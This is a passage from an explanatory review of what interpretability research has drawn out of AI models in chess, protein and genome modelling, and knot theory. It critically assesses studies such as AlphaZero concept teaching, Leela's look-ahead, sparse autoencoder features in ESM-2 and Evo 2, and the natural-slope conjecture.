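|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

These counts come from the 2025 article. The 2023 version reports a score of 44% for the fourth player after teaching. Both versions report that this player gained 6 percentage points, but the 2025 counts imply a gain of 9. Together, the players gave 13 correct answers out of 52 before teaching and 24 out of 51 after. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

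One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further up the board, where a black pawn could advance and attack it, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

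The teaching did not always work. Another concept involved gaining space while leaving a lost pawn uncaptured. Before the teaching, one player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this theme but missed some of the ideas behind it. In a later puzzle, the same player considered AlphaZero's pawn advance but rejected it.

### How much the grandmasters' scores prove

All four players improved, but the published study describes no control group. As in the test with student networks, some grandmasters could have studied random AlphaZero positions in the second phase and then attempted the same final puzzles. Without that comparison, the improvement might have come from the particular concepts, from an hour with AlphaZero's style of play, or from learning that the answers tend to be strange. Schut and colleagues raise the last possibility and reply that players at this level routinely look for unobvious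 moves anyway. That is plausible, but they did not test it. At least one participant, Kramnik, already knew AlphaZero's play because he had co-written the 2022 study of it.

The players solved different puzzles before and after so that they could not simply remember the answers. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, which prevents deliberate bias but does not guarantee that two sets of 12 are equally hard. A difference in difficulty could affect a result as small as the third player's improvement of two puzzles.

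The article calls the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If eight concepts improved, three did not change and two got worse, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, the ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts is at least 0.32. The gain is then at most about 2.7 times its standard error, instead of seven times. This is still evidence of a real improvement, but much weaker, and the researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

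It is also unclear which answers should count as correct. AlphaZero plays better chess than any human, so matching its move is usually a good sign. But the researchers did not require its move to be clearly better than the alternatives, because they feared losing interesting strategic positions. A player could therefore get no credit for an equally good move. In one puzzle, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw. The grandmaster agreed that the position was a draw but called the move "practically definitely a wrong move", since other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero's training assumes an opponent as strong as itself, so it does not reward moves for giving a weaker opponent those chances.

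Some of AlphaZero's preferences may also be accidents of training. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times and looked at a well-known opening, the Ruy Lopez, where many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two of the trained networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the remaining two gave the other reply a similar probability. Someone with only one of these networks might conclude that it had found the better reply. Searching a second training run for the same concepts would help separate facts about chess from habits of one network, and an engine of a different kind could check the moves.

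The scores may also understate how much the players learned. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but played something else, perhaps out of habit, and got no credit for mentioning it.

It is hard to say what the players learned. The concept behind the bishop manoeuvre also covers a puzzle in which White makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn advance in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as improving one's pieces while exploiting tactical weaknesses, but warn that this may not capture the full idea. They also mapped links between the new vectors and familiar concepts. This concept was linked to space and to recapturing pieces, but the map contained 29% of all possible links, so a link is weak evidence of what a concept means.

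Grandmasters can learn a concept that has no name because they are used to learning from examples. The researchers have published the puzzles, so other players can study them too. But a collection of puzzles is harder to check than a stated rule. Mathematicians stated and proved the knot theorem, but nobody has written down the rule behind the bishop puzzle, so the only way to find where that rule fails is to try more positions.

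The study gives fairly good evidence that AlphaZero's play contains ideas that top players miss and can begin to use after a few examples. It gives weaker evidence that each vector picks out one such idea. The players studied moves and never saw the vectors, which were used to group the puzzles. Even poorly grouped puzzles might have taught them something, because each came with analysis from a stronger player.

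### Where human concepts become harder to read

Schut and colleagues searched layers near the end of AlphaZero's network, where they expected more complex concepts. Later work on a different network also suggests that the concepts people have named fit the early layers best. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. The researchers trained probes for six familiar concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (secure squares for a knight deep in enemy territory). In the early layers, the best probes were right about 80 to 85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65% (guessing gives 50%).

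The researchers conclude that deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. A less dramatic explanation is that those layers no longer need the concept. Once the network has used control of the centre to rate the candidate moves, it may keep the ratings and drop the information that produced them. The probes could also explain the lower accuracy, since two of them used only the activation from which the network scores its move. In AlphaZero itself, accuracy for most concepts levelled off instead of collapsing.

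Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions, which the researchers take as a sign that the network had memorised patterns without grasping the concepts. Their abstract reports a drop of 10 to 20%, but the detailed results show drops of about 1.5 to 12 percentage points. The drop could also come from the probes rather than the network. A probe trained only on ordinary positions may have learned to detect something that happens to accompany a knight outpost in those positions, even if the network represents outposts well in both games.

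These results give someone hoping to learn chess a reason to search the later layers without a list of known concepts. They do not show that those layers contain anything useful, because a probe can fail to find a known concept such as king safety even if no better idea has replaced it.

### How a chess network chooses its move

Other researchers study chess networks to understand the networks themselves, not to improve anyone's chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network can learn to think ahead or relies entirely on rules of thumb about the current position. They used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, and switched off its search, so any looking ahead had to happen inside the network, in a single pass through its 15 layers.

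In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4 with checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. The researchers could test this because Leela keeps a separate activation for each of the 64 squares.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered Leela's answer but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the activation on one square with the activation on the same square from the altered position.

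Doing this in layer 10 to the square where the player's next move would land (h4 in the example) cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For the most influential ordinary square, the average cut was 0.55. A component in layer 12 often carries information from the next move's square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in this component to zero cut the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted where the player's next move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

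Together, the interventions and the probe are good evidence that Leela looks ahead, though this evidence covers only hard puzzles that it solves. Jenner and colleagues did not work out the full algorithm or test whether Leela compares several lines of play, as a search algorithm would.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined what happens when the same network gets a puzzle wrong. They adapted the logit lens, a technique that shows what move the network would choose if it stopped at a given layer. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but no longer did by the end of the network. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also credit Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess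 neural networks*, with finding more components involved in look-ahead.

Leela still looked ahead in these positions. The interventions produced similar patterns, though with somewhat smaller effects, and a probe could still read the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy. But the later layers treated risk differently, giving more weight to protecting the king and avoiding threats. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, which Leela usually replaced with a quiet move. Shifting the activations in layer 13 to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats let the network solve 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the same change raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, but the network then failed 129 puzzles that it had previously solved.

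A chess player learns almost nothing from this result, because the puzzles came from a public collection that included the solutions, and sacrifices are not a new idea. The result is useful for deciding when to trust Leela's first choice. It also shows that finding a working mechanism in a model may not be enough to predict the model's behaviour. An auditor who found the look-ahead component, confirmed that it was working and predicted that Leela would play the winning move would have been wrong in all 8,648 of those positions.

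## Proteins and genomes: what the learned features contain

A grandmaster who studies AlphaZero's moves can already read a chessboard, but even an expert can rarely tell what a protein does by reading its sequence, a string of several hundred letters that each stand for one of 20 common amino acids. Researchers therefore depend on databases, three-dimensional structures and, increasingly, other AI models to interpret a protein model's features.

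### Models of sequence and models of shape

ESM-2 is a protein language model. Its training typically hides about 15% of a sequence's letters and minimises

$$-\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_{\text{visible}})$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct amino acid $x_i$. The training data contain no structures. But sequences carry traces of structure, because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution: a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes to suit it. A network that picks up such pairs can use one to predict the other.

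AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms, having learned from structures determined in laboratories. It takes the protein's sequence and an alignment of related sequences from other organisms, which shows directly which positions in the sequence change together. ESMFold doesn't use an alignment. It passes ESM-2's activations to a second network, the folding trunk, which produces the structure.

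### From a feature to a missing database entry

In *InterPLM*, Elana Simon and James Zou studied the smallest version of ESM-2, which has 8 million weights and six layers. They ran 5 million sequences through it and trained SAEs on each layer to convert the 320 numbers for each amino acid into 10,240 features. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins that curators have reviewed. The concepts include binding sites, structural motifs and whole domains (large units that fold on their own).

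The comparison uses precision $P$, the share of a feature's active positions that have the label, and recall $R$, the share of labelled items that the feature finds. The two combine into

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Simon and Zou counted a domain as found if a feature fired anywhere in it, and one feature shows why recall needed this special definition. It fires on two conserved positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain and nowhere else, so its precision is perfect. But the domain is hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature covers only 1.1% of the labelled positions. If recall were counted by position, the feature's $F_1$ would be about 0.02. Counting by domain raises both recall and $F_1$ to 1.

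A feature matched a concept if its $F_1$ exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. In the best layer, 2,548 features passed, about a quarter of the dictionary, and they covered 143 concepts. At most 46 individual neurons in a layer passed, covering 15 concepts. An SAE trained on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights produced hundreds of features for single amino acids but none for the biological concepts. The matches to biological concepts therefore reflect something ESM-2 learned. Finding readable features would not have been enough to show this, because the shuffled model produced them too. A revised version of *InterPLM* also reports that a larger ESM-2, with 650 million weights, captures substantially more concepts.

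However, a match is weaker than it sounds, because a feature that finds 80% of the relevant domains passes with an $F_1$ of 0.53 even if 60% of its active positions lie outside those domains.

Some apparent errors of this kind turned out to be gaps in the database. Feature 939 in the fourth layer fires on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short stretch that binds metal in a family of enzymes. Every protein that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot except one, B2GFH1. The sequence around the active position in B2GFH1 closely resembled the labelled examples, and Simon and Zou found a Nudix motif listed for the protein in another database, InterPro.

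So the feature was right and Swiss-Prot was incomplete, but InterPro already had the missing annotation. The confirmation also came from sequence classification rather than from an experiment on B2GFH1. An SAE for a newer protein model, ESMC, also has a Nudix detector, which is feature 0 in *ESMC SAE Features*, the published list of its labels. This second detector makes it unlikely that the first was an accident of one network, though the motif itself was already known.

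Another feature suggested where sugar-attaching bacterial enzymes bind the sugar and a magnesium ion. Swiss-Prot had labels for these sites in one protein but not in others with the same activity. Simon and Zou propose the missing sites but say these need further validation.

More than 80% of features across the layers matched no Swiss-Prot concept, but such features can still respond to patterns biologists already know. One detects a hexapeptide beta helix, a structural motif that Swiss-Prot does not annotate. To describe these features, the researchers gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins that activated a feature to different degrees. Claude wrote a description of the feature and used it to predict how strongly other proteins would activate it. The median correlation between predicted and real values was 0.72 over 1,200 features. But Claude also received the database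 information for those proteins, so it may sometimes have relied on the name of a protein family without identifying what in the sequence activates the feature.

For the intervention, Simon and Zou chose a pattern simple enough to measure, the glycine at every third position in collagen. Three features respond to this pattern. Increasing their activation at one glycine made ESM-2 more likely to predict another at a hidden position three places later. Increasing features that respond to glycine in general affected only the edited position. This shows that ESM-2 can use the periodic features as their names suggest. No comparable test supports the Nudix feature or most of the other 2,548.

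### Looking for the cause of a property

Matching features to a database mostly finds what the database already contains. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, using the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. They trained a linear probe to predict a property of a protein from its SAE features, then inspected the features with the largest weights. This can suggest a role for a feature that has no label.

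For proteins that end up in the cell nucleus, the top features fire on nuclear localisation signals, the short sequences that get a protein through the nuclear membrane. One of them fires on a signal made of two parts separated by a linker of varying length. Biologists already knew about these signals, but Adams and colleagues argue that if they had not, the probe would have given them a strong hypothesis. That seems fair, although a signal is easier to recognise in a list of features when one already knows about it.

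The same method also found cruder predictors. In some layers, the probe for heat stability relied mostly on how much of each amino acid a protein contains, such as a lack of glutamine. In an early layer, the probe for disordered regions relied on a feature for the start of the chain, where many proteins happen to be disordered. A feature that helps predict whether a protein sits in a membrane fires on runs of alanine, and nobody has established why. Adams and colleagues list biased training data, flaws in the SAE or in ESM-2, and an undiscovered mechanism as possible explanations. They did not test any of their proposals in the lab.

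### Motifs and heat stability

A functional motif usually spans several neighbouring amino acids, but an ordinary SAE treats each position separately. Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, added a penalty that encourages each position to have features similar to those of at least one close neighbour. For each of 270 experimentally established motifs, they selected from 40,960 features the one that best distinguished positions inside the motif from those outside it. The median AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary SAE. Selecting the best of so many features inflates both numbers, though it should not favour one method much.

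MotifAE has 6,421 features that fire on coherent stretches of 5 to 30 amino acids, while the database of known motifs has only about 350 entries. Some of the unmatched features may correspond to motifs that nobody has catalogued, but about 400 features respond almost entirely to a single amino acid, and others respond to plain repeats.

Hou and colleagues also used laboratory measurements of how mutations affect the stability of 412 protein domains. They selected 1,404 features that helped predict these measurements and switched off the rest. On domains held back for testing, the median rank correlation with the measurements was 0.61, compared with 0.43 for the unmodified ESM-2 on the full set. This is experimental evidence that the selected features carry information about stability. They then designed domains that should be more stable, but evaluated the designs only on a computer.

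*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* makes similar use of existing experiments. Its method, which is not trained on those experiments, counts the positions at which a mutation silences a feature, such as one for an ATP-binding site. Mutations that silenced a feature at more positions caused a greater loss of protein function in the laboratory.

In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026), Murakami and colleagues went on to propose particular amino acids. They fine-tuned the 8-million-weight ESM-2 to predict the melting temperature of nanobodies, which are small, single-domain antibody fragments. They used 522 sequences for training and 147 for testing, and the model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the measured temperatures. They then trained an SAE on the fine-tuned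 model and examined the features that contributed most to its predictions.

The most important stabilising feature fires on a glutamic acid that helps nanobodies stay stable without the partner domain that ordinary antibodies have. Another fires on a cysteine that forms a well-known bond holding the fragment together. Two more point to less familiar candidates, a tyrosine at position 104 and a methionine at position 41. To check these, the researchers simulated nine mutations in three nanobodies and calculated how each would change the folding energy. A negative change means the mutation makes the protein more stable.

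| Nanobody | Mutation | Simulated energy change (kcal/mol) | Predicted change in melting temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 102, alanine to tyrosine | +2.11 | −0.75 |
| A | 103, valine to tyrosine | +0.13 | −0.22 |
| A | 104, phenylalanine to tyrosine | −1.65 | +0.58 |
| B | 40, histidine to methionine | −7.69 | +0.80 |
| B | 41, histidine to methionine | −8.89 | +1.11 |
| B | 42, glycine to methionine | −2.66 | +2.07 |
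| C | 141, glutamine to glycine | +0.66 | −2.18 |
| C | 22, serine to alanine | −0.46 | −1.69 |
| C | 23, cysteine to alanine | +1.40 | −17.57 |

The simulation and the prediction agree on the direction in eight of the nine cases, but much less on size. In nanobody B, the prediction ranks position 42 highest, but the simulation gives the smallest gain there. The prediction also shows that removing the cysteine bond would be very harmful, while in the simulation it is less harmful than the first mutation in the table. A gain of 8.89 kcal/mol is suspiciously large for one mutation, since the folded state of a typical protein is only about 5 to 15 kcal/mol more stable than the unfolded one.

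The simulations started from structures that AlphaFold 3 had predicted, so the study used one model's output to check another's. It reports no laboratory measurements of the nine mutants, though making them and measuring their melting temperatures would be a fairly ordinary experiment. Murakami and colleagues also say that several of the ten strongest features in each direction were hard to interpret.

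### A virus detector in a genome model

Evo 2 is a language model trained on DNA. It has 40 billion weights and learned from over 9 trillion letters of DNA from many kinds of organism, according to *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*, the page for its published SAE. The interpretability company Goodfire was part of the team behind the model, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2* page. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025) reports a wide range of features for known biological concepts. A later study of human DNA, *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, found SAE features more interpretable than Evo 2's raw activations in 42 of 55 comparisons.

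One feature, f/19746, fires on prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. Biologists have known about prophages for decades, but existing databases miss many of them, so a detector that does not depend on resemblance to known viruses would be valuable. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. It fired cleanly on the prophages in some genomes, but was noisy or fired elsewhere in others.

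The Matthews correlation coefficient is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. On this measure, the prophage feature scored 0.636, a conventional classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad, the best existing tool, scored about 0.79. The feature's score is impressive given that nobody trained it to find prophages, but geNomad is the better choice for a biologist who only wants to find them.

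The classifiers, run on Evo 2 and other DNA models, also flagged 305 regions that the reference annotations did not list. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed these by hand and judged 22 to be likely viruses and 92 to be possible ones. Most of the others showed only weak signs of a virus or looked like different kinds of mobile DNA. The review looked for genes that a working virus needs, such as those for its head and tail. This is better evidence than a model's score, but weaker than growing the virus in a lab.

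### When the label is wrong

Labels on protein features are harder to dispute than labels on language-model features, where any reader can look at the sentences that activate a feature labeled "legal language" and object. One of MotifAE's features matches 17 different motifs, and someone could easily have named it after the best match. All 17 lie at the end of the protein chain, and the feature has no predictive power for motifs elsewhere. It fires in 96% of proteins with a known motif at the chain end but only 39% of randomly chosen ones, so it isn't simply detecting chain ends. Liu, Lei and colleagues describe a related difficulty, that a single SAE feature often mixes several concepts.

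With tens of thousands of features to label, researchers increasingly leave the work to language models. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well this works on 141 features from Boltz-1, an open-source structure predictor similar to AlphaFold. In each trial, they showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 five stretches of protein, four that activated a given feature and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Claude was right at least half the time, the threshold for passing, on 17 of the 141 features, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

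Claude had the protein's name and nearby annotations, but it seems to have relied mostly on which amino acids the researchers had highlighted. A simple rule that used only those amino acids was right in 36.3% of all trials, compared with 34.3% for Claude, and passed 16 of the same 17 features. So the test mainly found features that fire on a consistent amino acid. The results also depended on a trivial setting, the maximum length of Claude's answers. On control features for known amino acids, Claude was right 17% of the time with a limit of 16 tokens (roughly a dozen words) and 97% with a limit of 512.

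Claude also wrote a description of each feature, in a separate step. Jedryszek and Crook turned each description into a prediction that they could check against database annotations. A description such as "fires on cysteines that hold a zinc ion" makes two claims, one about the amino acid and one about its surroundings, and the first can make the second look true. Suppose 0.5% of all amino acids hold zinc, but 10% of cysteines do. A feature that fires on random cysteines would hit zinc sites 20 times as often as chance and would appear to detect zinc. The fair comparison is with other cysteines:

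$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{P(\text{zinc site} \mid \text{cysteine, feature active})}{P(\text{zinc site} \mid \text{cysteine})}$$

This gives 1 for random cysteines. By this standard, all 17 descriptions were right about the amino acid, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about its surroundings were. In one of the more impressive of those 11, a feature fires on the histidine in a three-letter motif found in kinases, a large group of enzymes. It fired on 9 of the 23 examples in the data, and the histidines it fired on were 114 times as likely to be in the motif as a random histidine.

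Another common check is to retrain the SAE from a different random start, on the assumption that a real feature should reappear. This check would have discarded this histidine feature and all the zinc features. In a wider comparison, the best features for single amino acids reappeared 56% of the time, but the best features for biological functions reappeared only 15% of the time. A strict reproducibility filter would therefore remove many of the features that interest biologists most. Jedryszek and Crook did not intervene on any feature, so nobody knows whether Boltz-1 uses its zinc detectors when it predicts a structure.

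Automatic labelling has also been applied at a much larger scale, with GPT-5 labelling all 16,384 features of the ESMC dictionary and assigning 1,189 to catalytic function and 2,984 to binding sites. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used the features to sort microbial enzymes into 161 classes. Its best classifier was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 80.5% for BLASTp, a standard search for similar known sequences. BLASTp found no match for 12.6% of the proteins, and for those, a simpler version based on the features put the right class among its top five guesses 62.1% of the time. The features evidently carry information about function, but these scores don't show whether GPT-5's labels are correct, because the classifier doesn't use them.

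Hu and colleagues also report 169,859 uncharacterised proteins that may be enzymes. They found these by searching existing protein domain annotations for words associated with enzymes, not by using the SAE, and they describe the candidates as awaiting experiments. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* is more cautious, comparing features with more than 20 sources of annotation and with local structural similarities before relying on them.

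### What the models have taught about folding

A protein folds because physics favours some shapes over others. A model that predicts the right shape might have learned something about that physics, or it might have learned which sequence patterns go with which shapes.

For ESM-2, the evidence favours patterns. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, changed one amino acid at a time and recorded how the model's predictions shifted everywhere else:

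$$J_{ia,jb} = \ell_{jb}(x^{i \to a}) - \ell_{jb}(x)$$

Here $\ell_{jb}$ is the model's score for amino acid $b$ at position $j$, and $x^{i \to a}$ is the sequence $x$ with amino acid $a$ placed at position $i$. If changes at $i$ strongly affect the scores at $j$, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein. The researchers then hid parts of the sequence to find out which segments ESM-2 needs to recover a contact. They concluded that the model stores common motifs and the contacts between pairs of them.

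The SAE results fit this account. Many of the features Adams and colleagues found are specific to one protein family, including one for the central helix of beta-lactamases (enzymes that destroy penicillin) that barely responds to similar helices in other proteins. A model that relied on physics would be less likely to treat the same shape differently in different families. Still, evolution keeps proteins that fold, so the statistics of surviving sequences indirectly reflect physics, and a good enough summary of those statistics can predict structures very well.

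AlphaFold may have learned something closer to physics, an approximate energy function that rates how well a sequence suits a shape. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) proposed this in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*. They gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence and a candidate structure but withheld the alignment of related sequences, which contains the co-evolution data. They then scored each candidate by AlphaFold's confidence and by how closely its output resembled the candidate. These scores ranked good candidates above bad ones with state-of-the-art accuracy. They proposed that AlphaFold normally uses the alignment to find the right region among the enormous number of possible shapes.

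This does not contradict the work on ESM-2, since AlphaFold trained on structures and ESM-2 did not. But a network that had only learned what real proteins look like in fine detail, and nothing a physicist would call energy, should also rank candidates well. The two explanations predict different results for shapes unlike those in the training data. A true energy function should also correctly rate the half-folded forms that a chain passes through, and ranking finished candidates does little to test this.

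Researchers have also begun to look inside structure predictors. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained SAEs on the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 model that ESMFold is built on, and changed properties of the predicted structures by steering features. *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* (Vinod, Amini and colleagues, 2026) trained a mask for each of 39 structural categories. Each mask switched off the weights ESM-2 needed to predict hidden amino acids in that category, while preserving its predictions for everything else.

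Removing less than 3% of the weights was enough. The masks worked best for very broad categories, such as proteins made mainly of helices, and for very narrow ones, such as groups of close evolutionary relatives. They worked less well for intermediate categories, which group proteins by the overall arrangement of their parts. The researchers then passed the damaged model's activations to ESMFold's folding trunk. The predicted structures got significantly worse, even where the model still predicted hidden letters as well as before. ESMFold therefore depends on details in ESM-2's activations that the letter-prediction score does not measure.

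These experiments locate information that a predictor needs, but none of them shows how a protein folds. The layers of a folding trunk are steps in a calculation, not stages in a protein's physical folding. Training rewards only the final structure, so a network could assemble the parts in any order that works. An account of folding would have to include which parts form first, how fast they form and which mutations slow them down. Laboratories can measure all of these, so a researcher who extracted such an account from AlphaFold or ESMFold could check it against those measurements.

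## From a reading of the model to a tested hypothesis

Most of the protein and DNA features described so far have yet to be tested outside a computer. Two groups, one working on knot theory and the other on Alzheimer's disease, have taken ideas from a network further. Each group trained a network to make a prediction, used attribution to find out which information the network used, and turned that information into quantities people can calculate. Each then stated a simple relationship that it could test without the network. The mathematicians tested theirs with a proof, and the Alzheimer's researchers tested theirs on blood samples from 25 people.

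### From a dozen measurements to three

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Two loops count as the same knot if someone could deform one into the other without cutting it. To tell knots apart, mathematicians calculate *invariants*, quantities that such a deformation cannot change. The signature, a whole number, is an algebraic invariant. Other invariants, such as volume, describe the geometry of the space around the knot. The two kinds come from very different branches of mathematics, and nobody knew of a connection between the signature and the geometric ones.

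Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, looked for one by training a small network, with three layers of 300 units, to predict a knot's signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. This network, the one Duede discusses, was right 78% of the time. Its errors were never larger than 2, which is the gap between neighboring possible values because a knot's signature is always even.

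The team then measured how sensitive the network was to each input $x_i$:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $L$ is the network's error on a knot, and the average runs over $N$ knots. If $r_i$ is large, a small change in measurement $i$ has a large effect on the error. Three measurements stood out, but because gradients can mislead, the team trained a second network on those three alone. It did as well as the original, so the other measurements had added almost nothing.

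### The natural slope

The three numbers describe the surface of a tube around the knot. One loop on this surface, the meridian, goes once around the tube, and another, the longitude, runs once along its length. Cutting the surface along both loops and laying it flat gives a parallelogram. Its sides are the longitude, with length $\lambda$, and the meridian, which the complex number $\mu$ describes. The network relied on $\lambda$ and on the real and imaginary parts of $\mu$.

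Imagine an ant that sets off from the meridian at a right angle and walks straight along the tube. It eventually meets the meridian again, but usually not at the point where it started. Compared with the longitude, its path has slipped around the tube by some number of turns, which need not be a whole number. The mathematicians named this number the *natural slope*:

$$\text{slope}(K) = \text{Re}(\lambda/\mu) = \frac{\lambda\,\text{Re}(\mu)}{|\mu|^2}$$

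If the parallelogram is a rectangle, the slope is 0. The more it leans, the further the slope is from 0. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give the values for two knots:

| Knot | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Slope | Twice the signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevedore knot | 3.93 | 0.72 + 1.02i | 1.83 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 + 0.51i | −18.61 | −16 |

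In both, the slope is close to twice the signature. A linear model that used only the slope was right for 78% of the test knots, as often as the original network. The slope therefore captured all the information about the signature that the network had extracted from the geometry. The mathematicians had to work out for themselves how to combine the quantities that attribution had identified.

### A conjecture that fitted the data and was false

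The team's first conjecture was that there are constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ such that every hyperbolic knot $K$ satisfies

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\text{vol}(K) + c_2$$

where $\sigma$ is the signature. In other words, the slope and twice the signature could differ a lot only in knots with a large volume. The conjecture fitted several large data sets. The team had generated about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and another million from random diagrams with 80 crossings.

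The mathematicians then built about 36,000 knots from braids of a special form, designed to break the conjecture, and some of the knots did. The proof paper explains how. Adding $q$ full twists to three strands that run in the same direction in a suitable knot changes the slope by about $-9q$ and twice the signature by about $-8q$ when $q$ is large, so each twist widens the gap between them by about 1. The volume stays below a fixed limit however many twists are added, so no bound on the gap that depends on volume alone can hold.

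Twisting also creates very short loops in the space around the knot, which make the *injectivity radius*, inj, small. The mathematicians eventually proved that the gap is at most $c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$, which grows as the radius shrinks. The radius is not particularly small for most knots in the data, so the bound remains useful. For the knots the team examined, $c$ must be at least 0.234, and the team conjectures that 0.3 is enough.

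The proof divides the space around the knot into tetrahedra and uses them to build a surface whose edge is the knot. The number of tetrahedra, and so the complexity of the surface, is at most a constant times $\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$. A 1978 theorem by Gordon and Litherland then gives the signature from that surface. The argument covers every hyperbolic knot, including twisted ones that almost never appear in a random sample.

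Another pattern in the plots also had exceptions. Knots with a large signature for their volume always seemed to have a $\mu$ whose real part had the same sign as the signature, but Davies and colleagues constructed a knot for which the signs differ. Such exceptions are a problem for any extraction method that learns from samples, because a network can be accurate on nearly all the sampled knots while the general statement drawn from it is false.

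### How much the network contributed

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) divided the knot project into 11 steps and found that only two used machine learning. The network showed that a relationship existed, and attribution narrowed the inputs to three. People chose the original measurements, invented the slope, proposed and disproved the first conjecture, and proved the second. Davis argued that conventional statistics would probably have been enough, because there were only about 12 inputs and three of them had a fairly simple relationship to the signature. He did not do that analysis himself.

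The proof paper gives his argument some support. It describes early scatter plots comparing many pairs of invariants, in which the closest and least expected link was between the signature and the real part of $\mu$. A mathematician with that plot might have found the slope without attribution. But the same paper credits machine learning with revealing the relationship, and Google DeepMind (2021) says attribution guided Marc Lackenby, one of the mathematicians, to the slope. It is unclear from these accounts how much the plots had already suggested. The attribution was also fairly shallow, since it used the network's gradients but did not examine what any layer computed.

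The same *Nature* article contains a better case for attribution. For 40 years, mathematicians had suspected that they could calculate a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial from a certain graph, a network of points joined by edges. Some of these graphs have more than 360,000 points, so nobody can find a pattern by looking at them. Davies and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the polynomial from the graph, then used attribution to find the points that mattered most to its predictions.

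One type of edge, the *extremal reflections*, was more common among those points than in the graphs as a whole. The mathematicians had not expected this, and the network had never received the labels that distinguish the types. The observation led them to divide each graph into two parts, and they proved that one particular such division always gives the polynomial. After checking about three million graphs, they also conjectured that *any* such division works. Davis accepts that simpler statistics would not have served the same purpose here.

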